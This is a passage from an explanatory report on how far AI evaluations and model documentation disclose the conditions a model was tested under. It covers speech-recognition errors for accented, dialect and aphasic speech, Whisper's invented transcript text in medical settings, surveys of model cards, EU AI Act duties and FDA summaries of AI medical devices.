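The study tested only 16 recognisers, so it could easily have missed a slow improvement in the other six sets. It is also weaker evidence about the best product available at each date, because some of the developers were trying to cover more languages rather than set records in English. Its most useful finding for a buyer may be that new releases can be much worse than old ones. On some accents, the error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation to the next. Developers could easily miss this, because only 12 of the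 61 evaluations in their technical reports accounted for accents at all.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined how two regular features of the dialect contribute to recognition errors, using 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. The features were leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening a final pair of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening an ending mostly affected recognition of that word. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to these features did not consistently decrease. A seller therefore cannot safely infer from a lower average error rate that a new model has fixed a known problem with a dialect.

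### How an average hides a group

Aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, can make people pause, repeat themselves or speak in fragments. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people who have aphasia and 216 who don't. The average error rate was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent types and 21% for those with non-fluent types. It was 31% for speakers with global aphasia, the most severe type, though there were only 12 of them in the study. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current products may do better.

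Suppose a company tests a recogniser on 100 recordings, ten of them from people with global aphasia. Speakers with aphasia said 27 words per recording on average in this study, and the others said 100. The last column shows an invented update that helps most speakers and harms the rest:

| | Words | Errors at first | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 recordings without aphasia | 9,000 | 630 (7%) | 540 (6%) |
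| 10 recordings with global aphasia | 270 | 84 (31%) | 108 (40%) |
| All recordings | 9,270 | 714 (7.7%) | 648 (7.0%) |

The system mistranscribes nearly a third of the words spoken by one speaker in ten, but its overall word error rate is only 0.7 percentage points above the rate for everyone else. Word error rate counts words instead of people, so speakers who say little barely affect it. The company could truthfully announce that the update made fewer errors overall, even if it made more errors for these ten speakers.

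The best product can also depend on the group. Whisper came third of the six services for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe. The best product can also depend on how the tester treats hesitations. Whisper beat Amazon's service when Mei and colleagues left most repetitions and false starts in the correct transcript, but lost to it when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference wanted the cleaned-up transcript.

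### Sentences nobody said

Some errors matter far more than their share of the words would suggest. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines text that Whisper made up. The researchers ran 13,140 short interview segments, 5,335 of them from people with aphasia, through OpenAI's paid service twice, in April and May 2023. They compared the two runs, since invented text tends to change from one run to the next, and then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand.

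Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they compared the two runs and then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand.

The researchers found invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or false health details. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

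Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Longer stretches without speech made it more likely. Some of the invented text was typical of the end of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that Whisper had learned from video captions what often comes after someone stops talking.

Invented passages barely raise the word error rate. The segments averaged about 14 words, so adding 14 invented words to 1.4% of them raises the rate by only 1.4 points. But the chance of an invented passage grows quickly with the length of the recording. The segments averaged ten seconds, and if every ten seconds carried the same independent 1.4% risk, a ten-minute consultation would have a 57% chance of containing at least one invented passage.

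### The warning and the clinics

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed from the start, in 2022, that Whisper's remaining errors included "complete hallucination." OpenAI's *Model Card* recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly advises users to test it in their own setting first.

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann's Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources aren't fully independent.) Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* names another vendor, Hint Health, which had added OpenAI's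 paid Whisper service to its app for recording consultations.

The warning had little force. OpenAI told The Verge (2024) that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of the paid service, but that it only makes recommendations for the free model, which anyone can download. A vendor can also argue that the warning's wording doesn't cover its product, because the product only writes notes and the doctor makes the decisions.

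Other distributors weakened the warning further. Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* page advises "caution in high-risk domains". NVIDIA describes large-v3 as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's card. A hospital that buys a finished product may never see any of these pages.

Nabla (2024) replied that it doesn't sell plain Whisper. It had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, using 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. Software splits each draft note into separate facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's context. The clinician reviews the note soon after the visit. Nabla added that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

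The evidence on varied data supports training on medical conversations. The check on the notes is less reassuring because it compares them with the transcript, not the recording. If the recogniser invents a plausible symptom, a note that includes it will still match the transcript. The clinician might notice the error but often can't replay the recording, since Nabla stores audio only when the clinician, the employer and the patient all agree. The company defends this policy on privacy grounds, which is reasonable, but the policy also makes a lack of complaints weaker evidence that the notes are accurate.

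Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported running its model on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*, and human reviewers found no invented text. That is an improvement on those segments, but *Careless Whisper* had selected them because plain Whisper failed on them, and a retrained model might fail on others. The segments also came from interviews about fairy tales and daily life, not medical visits.

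The same objection applies to part of the original study. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text in the output of products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on those 187 segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. It would have been fairer to search all 13,140 segments for each product's own failures.

### What has changed since

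OpenAI's paid service improved quickly. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The researchers found one new case in a random sample of 250 segments, but that sample is too small to show how far the overall rate had fallen.

The free Whisper model still has trouble with silence and noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set of recordings and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The rate depends on the sounds in the test, so neither 40.3% nor 86.9% can serve as a general hallucination rate.

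Other developers' models now write text for audio without speech too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that recognisers based on Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR did so for 25–29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. Better methods exist, but customers need to find out whether the product they are buying uses one.

### Leaderboards and clinics

Current recognisers are very accurate on the usual tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems and 12 collections of recordings by March 2026. On short English recordings, the best system, from Cohere, had an average error rate of 5.4%, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3. On long recordings, ElevenLabs' product had the lowest error rate, at 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for Cohere's.

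A leaderboard is a good way to compare systems because it scores them all by the same rules, but it is less useful for predicting the error rate in a particular workplace. The Open ASR Leaderboard includes meetings, earnings calls, talks, podcasts, audiobooks and the European Parliament, so it is quite relevant to a company that captions business meetings. It also includes the CORAAL interviews, but only in the test of long recordings, where their results are averaged with others. It has no collection devoted to medical consultations, children or people with speech disorders. Most of the recordings are public, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that no system was trained on them.

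Some tests do use clinical speech. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) compares recognisers on German interviews about patients' medical histories. The researchers found that Voxtral, a free general-purpose model from Mistral, was excellent without further training. They still want to measure errors in medical vocabulary and how much information is lost.

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes a separate error rate for 19,373 medical terms, including drugs, diagnoses and symptoms, because a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. This rate would catch that error but would probably miss a dropped "no" before "fever". For *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians instead compared what doctors and patients had said with the transcripts and labelled the clinical impact of each discrepancy. These labels are closer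 to what a hospital needs to know, but producing them takes expert time, so the researchers trained a language model to imitate the clinicians' judgements.

Recordings from the clinics where a product will run are the most direct evidence, since they include the real microphones, accents and pauses. They are also confidential, so outsiders can rarely repeat the test. But a vendor would need relatively little audio to check for invented text. To support a claim that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 ten-second segments, the vendor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen segments with no invented text. That is just over eight hours of audio, or somewhat more if failures cluster in particular visits. Nabla had already annotated 7,000 hours for training.

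## What model cards say about the domain of use

Most buyers can't test a model on thousands of labelled examples before they pay for it, so they depend on what its developer writes about it. They usually find this in a model card, like the Hugging Face page for the academic-text model behind Workado's detector, or the card in which OpenAI warned against high-risk uses of Whisper. A good card would let buyers compare the domain the model was tested on with their own inputs, but surveys suggest that most cards are not detailed enough for this.

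### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format. They wanted developers to release each model with a record of one or two pages, much as electronics manufacturers publish datasheets that show how a component performs under different conditions. These parts of the card matter most for the domain of use:

| Part of the card | What the developer should write | Example from the proposal |
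|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind | Recognising plants worldwide, or only in the Pacific Northwest |
| Out-of-scope uses | Related uses that people might try by mistake | "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that could affect performance | Skin type, camera lens, lighting |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets the developer tested on, and why | Photographs of celebrities |
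| Training data | The same detail, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential | Comments from online forums |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates for older men |

The prompt on factors is unusually useful because it lets readers see the gaps in the testing. Developers list every factor likely to affect performance, then list the factors they report results for, and explain any difference between the two lists.

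One of the example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, lists eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. It gives results for only gender and age, because the public dataset had no labels for the others. The training and test photographs come from the same collection of celebrity pictures, so the test was internal. The intended uses include describing pictures to blind people, whose photographs would mostly show people who aren't celebrities. But Mitchell and colleagues chose the dataset only as a proof of concept, and readers of the card can see how narrow the test was.

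The results by group also show that when the model reports a smile, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An average across all groups would hide this difference.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing on difficult cases as well as typical ones. For example, a company building a model for a workplace where the staff are all similar should test it on people like the staff, and separately on people on whom it might perform worse, such as children and the elderly. They also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards.

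The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, asks even more directly about a model's expected performance on "data with different distributions". This sample question is in its documentation guidance, in the part on model integration that follows *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*. The Partnership also points out that a developer who clearly states a model's limits may gain some protection if someone else misuses it.

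### How carmakers describe the same thing

Engineers of automated vehicles have a more demanding version of the intended-use field. SAE International, the engineering association that defines the standard levels of driving automation, calls it the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, which can include road type, region, speed, weather and time of day. For example, a company might design a system for motorways in Germany, in dry weather and daylight, below 60 km/h.

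An operational design domain is more useful than a phrase like "for drivers everywhere" because the car can check many of the conditions itself. It can use its position to determine whether it is on a motorway, and its sensors to detect rain. The design also has to cover what happens when the car is about to leave the domain. A level 3 system prompts the driver to take over, while a level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe state without help.

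Most AI models have no built-in check that an input falls within their domain of use. A detector trained on research abstracts will still return a score if a customer pastes in a product advertisement. Software could check some conditions automatically, such as the language of a text or the resolution of an image. It would be much harder to check whether a hospital's doctors define pneumonia the same way as the doctors who labelled the training data.

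A company could declare a wide operational design domain after testing its system in only part of it, so the declaration doesn't prove that the system works throughout. But the list of conditions at least shows outsiders what to test.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. The card gives the exact image size and lists conditions in which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. A shop owner could check a security camera against that list in a few minutes.

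### What developers fill in

PeopleNet was an exception. Bhat and colleagues collected 132 documents in 2022: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 pages for models whose developers didn't mention model cards. They turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes/no questions. Several people practised on shared examples until they mostly agreed, and then one of them rated every document.

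Only 32% of the documents explained when not to use the model. More than half described its intended inputs, but usually very vaguely. One developer described a model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", from which users can learn that it is for Dutch text but not whether it suits news, social media or transcripts of speech.

A model card's headings can make it look more complete than it is. Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that 60% of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no card. They also sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards by hand. Of these cards, 52.4% had an intended-use heading, but 31% had the heading with nothing under it, so about 21% had any text there.

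*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to sort the sections of all 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers had filled in a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Of the filled-in sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. Most developers apparently found it easier to describe how they had built a model than where it would work, probably because they already knew the training settings but had to test the model to find out where it failed.

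Some later figures are higher. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they detailed, merely mentioned or omitted each topic. About 60% at least mentioned out-of-scope use. The cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so a buyer comparing ten models might have to look for the same information under ten headings.

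*Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular model cards for keywords and found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found very little. The tool's output included a description for almost every model, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. It included technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and an intended use for none.

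The zero is probably a fault of the tool, since many cards do have an intended-use section. The tool puts information into fixed fields and may not recognise text under an unexpected heading, which could easily happen given the 97 labels in the smaller survey.

### Why these numbers don't show a trend

Here are the surveys in order of when the researchers collected the cards, as far as they give dates:

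| Survey | Documents | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | Two people sorted sections | 52.4% had an intended-use heading, and about 21% had text under it |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from several sources, 2022 | One person answered yes/no questions | 32% explained when not to use the model |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keywords | 17.4% had a filled-in limitations section |
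| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Three levels of detail | About 60% mentioned out-of-scope use |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Automatic tool | 16.7% had technical limitations |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Keywords | 67% had a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse |

The share of cards with out-of-scope uses may have risen from 2022 to 2025, but the surveys that found 32% and 60% differ too much to establish this. The 2022 sample included 30 pages whose developers hadn't adopted model cards, while the 2025 sample consisted entirely of Hugging Face cards. The 2025 survey also counted even superficial mentions. If both samples had been random, the margins of error would still be about 8 and 10 percentage points. For the 12 cards out of 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41%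 to 87%.

The share of models with a limitations section also depends on which models are counted. In the October 2022 data, 17.4% of the cards have one, but only 7.5% of all models do, since most models had no card. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, the share is 39%. This last figure is probably the most useful to a buyer choosing between well-known products, while the second better reflects the habits of developers in general.

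The surveys also count different things. A model's limitations may include slow responses and social biases as well as kinds of input it can't handle. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis that found disclosed training datasets for 14% of 159,000 Hugging Face models. The tool in the 2026 survey found dataset information for 39%. Disclosure may have improved, but the later survey left out models with few downloads, whose documentation is often worse.

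Surveys that look only at model cards can miss information published elsewhere. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, scored 26 code-writing models on what their developers disclosed about ethical sourcing, such as the energy used in training and how the data was obtained. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone and 2.82 after they followed links to papers and other documents. Information about the domain of use might well be scattered in the same way. Bhat and colleagues mostly ignored linked papers because they wanted to know what an ordinary user would find. In their sample, 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points.

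### Disclaimers that fit any model

A filled-in section may still contain nothing specific. Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in filled-in limitations sections by theme and found that, among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is for demonstration only.

They also quote two warnings about training data. One developer writes that the model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of every model and so doesn't help anyone choose between them. Another developer says that its model was trained mainly on biomedical data and may do worse in other domains. A law firm could act on that warning, even without an estimate of how much worse the model would do.

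A survey that counts filled-in sections gives developers the same credit for a generic warning as for a specific one. A warning that would still be true on a competitor's card, such as "results may vary", probably doesn't describe the domain of use. A sentence like "we did not test photographs taken at night" does describe it.

Vague disclaimers can make a broad advertisement look more careful than it is. If a company advertises a model for all hospitals and writes in the model card that hospitals should do their own testing, it leaves the testing to its customers without narrowing its claim. The advice is still good, as the Danish results for the brain-haemorrhage detector showed, but it should accompany the developer's own results.

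### Cards from the largest developers

Large AI companies test their models much more than most Hugging Face users do, and their cards reflect this. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists tests in areas including software engineering, mathematics, science, long documents, computer use, professional work, healthcare, life sciences and tasks in several languages. A system card is longer than a model card and covers a model's safety as well as its abilities.

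The areas listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) include coding, knowledge work, scientific reasoning, long documents and computer use. The company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card gives more specific results for bioinformatics, separating problems that people can solve from ones they find difficult. The four models with results scored 81–88% on the solvable problems and 34–49% on the difficult ones. A laboratory can learn more from these separate scores than from an average.

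A list of subjects still describes a tested domain only loosely. "Healthcare" could mean exam questions, doctors' notes or conversations with worried patients, and a model might be much better at one than another. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* states that the model supports over 140 languages, but "support" could mean anything from drafting fluent legal documents to producing recognisable sentences. A company that wants to use the model in Yoruba needs a score for Yoruba, preferably on the kind of text the company works with.

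Statements of intended use tend to be much broader than the tests. Google describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises", which covers nearly all potential customers. It lists the use cases for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* as agentic workflows (tasks the model carries out in many steps by itself), coding, and business processes that last several weeks, which could include almost any office work.

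A model's known limitations can be hard to find. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, then refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card for more. That card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A customer has to open four documents to read them all, and the last describes a larger model from eight months earlier.

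Google has a reasonable excuse for not repeating limitations in every model card. It published or updated the cards for three successive Flash models within about six weeks in 2026, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*. Many limitations presumably carry over between versions, and copying them into every card would be tedious.

Referring readers to another model's card is harder to justify for a robotics model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, and referred readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the known limitations. A robot has to deal with cameras, lighting and moving objects, which are the kinds of instruments and surroundings that Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list. A card for a general model that mostly writes text and code is unlikely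 to cover them.

### Models that anyone can modify

An open-weight model is one whose weights (its internal numbers) anyone can download, change and build into a product. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that model cards don't serve the people who do this. They found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

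Safety sections in model cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. Developers also train many models partly on the outputs of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard way, so someone who builds on such a model can't tell which behaviors it inherited.

A model card can inform users, but it doesn't legally bind them. An acceptable use policy might bind them, but 61.4% of the models had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences leave little room for restrictions on use because they grant broad rights to use and modify the model. They therefore want developers to combine more detailed safety cards with standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models.

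The legal remedies would help more with deliberate misuse than with honest mistakes about where a model works. A licence could forbid hospitals from using a model, but permitted users would still have to rely mainly on the model card to judge whether the model works for their patients.

If a company adapts an open-weight model to insurance letters and the original developer hasn't disclosed its training data, the company can describe only the data it used itself. It can still test the adapted model on a representative sample of insurance letters and report the result. That result would support a claim about insurance letters whatever the original training data contained, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about other documents.

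Chae and colleagues also found that, among these 500 models, downloads barely predicted how much safety documentation a card contained. Customers evidently don't choose models for their documentation, so developers have little commercial reason to improve it.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this documentation compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people, and specify what input data it needs or describe the training and test data.

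Article 15 requires the provider to declare in those instructions the accuracy figures and the metrics used. Article 10 requires the training and test data to reflect the setting of use, including its geography, context and people's behaviour, as far as the intended purpose requires.

These rules reinforce each other because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales material. A provider that advertises a recruitment tool for the whole of Europe would find it hard to defend data from one country. The provider could collect more data or narrow the advertisement.

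However, the Act sets no general minimum accuracy, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives providers some room to leave out results by group. The instructions go to the organisations that use the system, so a buyer who is still comparing products may not see them.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. Systems for listed uses such as recruitment and education now have until 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

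Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to tell companies that build on their models which tasks the models are for, what kinds of system they can be used in, and what type of data they were trained on. The required information does not include accuracy for each language or subject. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from these duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so the Act does little for the users Chae and colleagues are concerned about.

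### A domain statement, rewritten

Suppose a company sells LeafCheck, an invented phone app that looks for late blight, a disease of potatoes and tomatoes. Its card reads:

> LeafCheck detects crop disease from a photo with 96% accuracy. It is designed for farmers, agronomists and food companies. As with any AI model, results may vary.

A tomato grower in Spain would reasonably conclude that the app is for them. Here is a version that separates what the company knows from what it hopes:

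> This model is intended to help growers decide which potato plants to inspect for late blight, not to decide whether to destroy a crop without an inspection. It was trained on 48,000 daylight phone photographs of single potato leaves from 40 farms in the Netherlands, taken from 2022 to 2024 and labelled by plant pathologists. It was tested at the threshold that the app uses, on the four sets of photographs below, none of which were in the training data.

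| Tested domain | Diseased / healthy leaves | Diseased leaves caught | Healthy leaves wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato, daylight, the same Dutch farms | 1,000 / 1,000 | 96% (±1) | 4% (±1) |
| Potato, daylight, 12 farms in Poland | 400 / 400 | 88% (±3) | 7% (±3) |
| Potato, at night with flash, the same Polish farms | 100 / 100 | 71% (±9) | 10% (±6) |
| Tomato, daylight, 5 greenhouses in Spain | 200 / 200 | 54% (±7) | 12% (±5) |

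> Untested: other crops and diseases, leaves with two diseases, drone images, farms in other countries, and photographs taken after 2025.

The original 96% is still there, in the first row, but a reader can now see that it comes from an internal test. The tomato grower can see that the app misses nearly half of the diseased leaves. For a Polish potato farmer, the second row is the best guide, although even that needs some care. If one leaf in 20 is diseased, the share of flags that are right is

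(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.07) = 40%

The company could add that figure to the card, because most farmers won't calculate it themselves. It could also give separate results for each of the 12 Polish farms. The margins in the table are valid only if the photographs are independent, but photographs from one farm tend to be alike, so the margin for a thirteenth farm is wider than ±3.

The "untested" line takes the company almost no effort to write, since it requires no new data. It can't be complete, because nobody can list every way a photograph might be unusual. The company should therefore focus on uses its customers are likely to try, which it can learn about from support requests and its own advertisements.

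A seller might worry that such a candid card would drive customers away. A little evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had had short ones or none, and compared the models' weekly downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in one batch and didn't clearly change for the 26 in the other, whose test period included Thanksgiving. The researchers didn't test the effect of admitting to a poor result, so LeafCheck's seller might still lose some tomato growers, who would otherwise be paying for an app that misses 46% of their diseased leaves.

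## Whether evaluation reports disclose what was covered

Other evaluation reports (documents that give a model's test results) could be as informative as LeafCheck's rewritten card. They include research papers, system cards and regulators' summaries of medical devices. Several research groups have checked such reports and found that readers often can't tell which patients, equipment, languages or tasks the tests covered.

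### Summaries of medical devices

Medical devices in the United States are the easiest to count, because the FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised and publishes summaries of the evidence. Almost all of them reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't always require independent clinical evidence for the new device.

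A 2025 study examined the public records of all 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023:

| Information | Share of devices whose summary includes it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Separate results for groups of patients | 8.7% |
| Patients' demographics | 4.5% |

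Study design was missing for 46.7% of the devices, sample size for 53.3% and demographics for 95.5%. Some gaps should be expected, because some of the devices are scanners with AI in their software, and sensitivity may not be the right measure for those. But any company that tested a device on patients could at least report how many patients there were and their ages.

The study's abstract describes the missing sample sizes as those of the training data, but its results section just calls them sample sizes. The median reported size was 300 participants, which would be very few for training an image-reading network, so many of the reported sizes are probably those of test sets. If 10% of 300 patients have the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

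Among the summaries that give the number of sites, the median is four. A device that worked at four randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 53% of all hospitals (the 95% confidence bound). More than four in five summaries don't give the number of sites, so a buyer can't do even this calculation from them.

A smaller study suggests that buyers can learn more by looking beyond the FDA's summaries. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* describes a 2025 research letter about 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, most of which measure the size of brain structures. The researchers looked for information on training and validation data in both FDA summaries and journal articles:

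| Number of devices with | In FDA summaries | In journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Any information on training data | 10 | 5 |
| Ages of the patients in the training data | 2 | 4 |
| Any information on validation data | 2 | 10 |
| Ages of the patients in the validation data | 0 | 8 |
| Race or ethnicity in the validation data | 1 | 0 |

For 12 of the 24 devices, they found nothing about either kind of data in either place. For 23, the information on disease status, age, sex, race and ethnicity was incomplete.

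Validation data are more useful to a buyer than training data, and the journal articles covered them much better. The 95.5% figure for missing demographics probably overstates what a determined buyer couldn't find, since 39.4% of the 691 devices had at least one related journal article. But a busy hospital may not search for those articles, and an article may describe an older version of the device.

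Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*. The public documents mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks for 55.8% of the devices and contained nothing specific about AI for 15.6%. Even the better documents might not help a hospital much, because knowing that a device uses a convolutional network doesn't tell it whether anyone tested the device on portable scanners. More relevantly, the documents cited prospective validation, in which researchers plan a study before collecting its data, for fewer than 20% of the devices.

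### Missing disclosure and missing evidence

If a summary has no results for women over 70, a hospital can't tell whether the company tested the device on them without publishing the result or never tested it on them. The difference affects what to do about the gap, because publishing an existing result takes little effort, while a new study at ten hospitals could take years.

The count of 691 devices measures gaps in public disclosure. It can't show how much testing the companies did, because the FDA's reviewers may have seen results that the public summaries omit.

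A study from August 2026 comes closer to measuring how much evidence is missing. According to HealthDay (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a trial registry and a database of medical articles for studies of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or hospital readmission.

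Companies may still have measured the accuracy of the other devices. A brain-haemorrhage detector's sensitivity could be well documented at 30 hospitals without any trial of whether it helps patients survive. The search would also miss a study that a company neither registered nor published. The headline of AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* therefore slightly overstates the evidence, although hospitals can't use an unpublished study.

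The researchers told AuntMinnie that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also has information that clinicians can't read. They gave MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, as one example. But outsiders can read at least part of MAUDE, since the study of 691 devices used it to find 489 reported adverse events involving 36 of them.

Even a published trial may have left out some of the patients a hospital treats. According to Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, almost all the trials excluded children, and many excluded people who don't speak English. A third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant patients, though that may be a single trial, since only three radiology devices had a registered trial. Ordóñez advises buyers to ask who was excluded and whether the patients in the study resemble their own. The first question is useful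 for judging the Seoul test of haemorrhage detectors, which excluded 29% of the scans, including types that had caused errors elsewhere.

### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that would fill most of these gaps if manufacturers followed it. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions for users, should cover:

- the equipment that the device works with
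- the sources, study sites and sample sizes of the development data and the test data
- the demographics of the patients in the development data
- performance, with confidence intervals
- performance for important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics, location and equipment
- all known limitations, such as having few training examples of a rare form of the disease

Under the guidance, companies should disclose more in their applications to the FDA, but buyers may not see these applications. An application should name the sites, give the dates of data collection, and describe how the company kept test data away from the model's developers. It should also explain why the test is a robust external validation. In general, the test data should come from sites that supplied no development data.

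This last recommendation helps expose shortcuts like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs. The FDA gives a similar example, melanoma photographs that include a ruler.

If a company makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, such as children, it should test enough people in that subgroup to get a statistically sound result. Otherwise, it only needs to try to include a reasonable number. This is a sensible compromise, since testing every subgroup thoroughly would be very expensive, but it means a hospital should check the confidence interval before relying on a subgroup's result.

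The draft also includes a sample model card, which manufacturers may use if they find it helpful.

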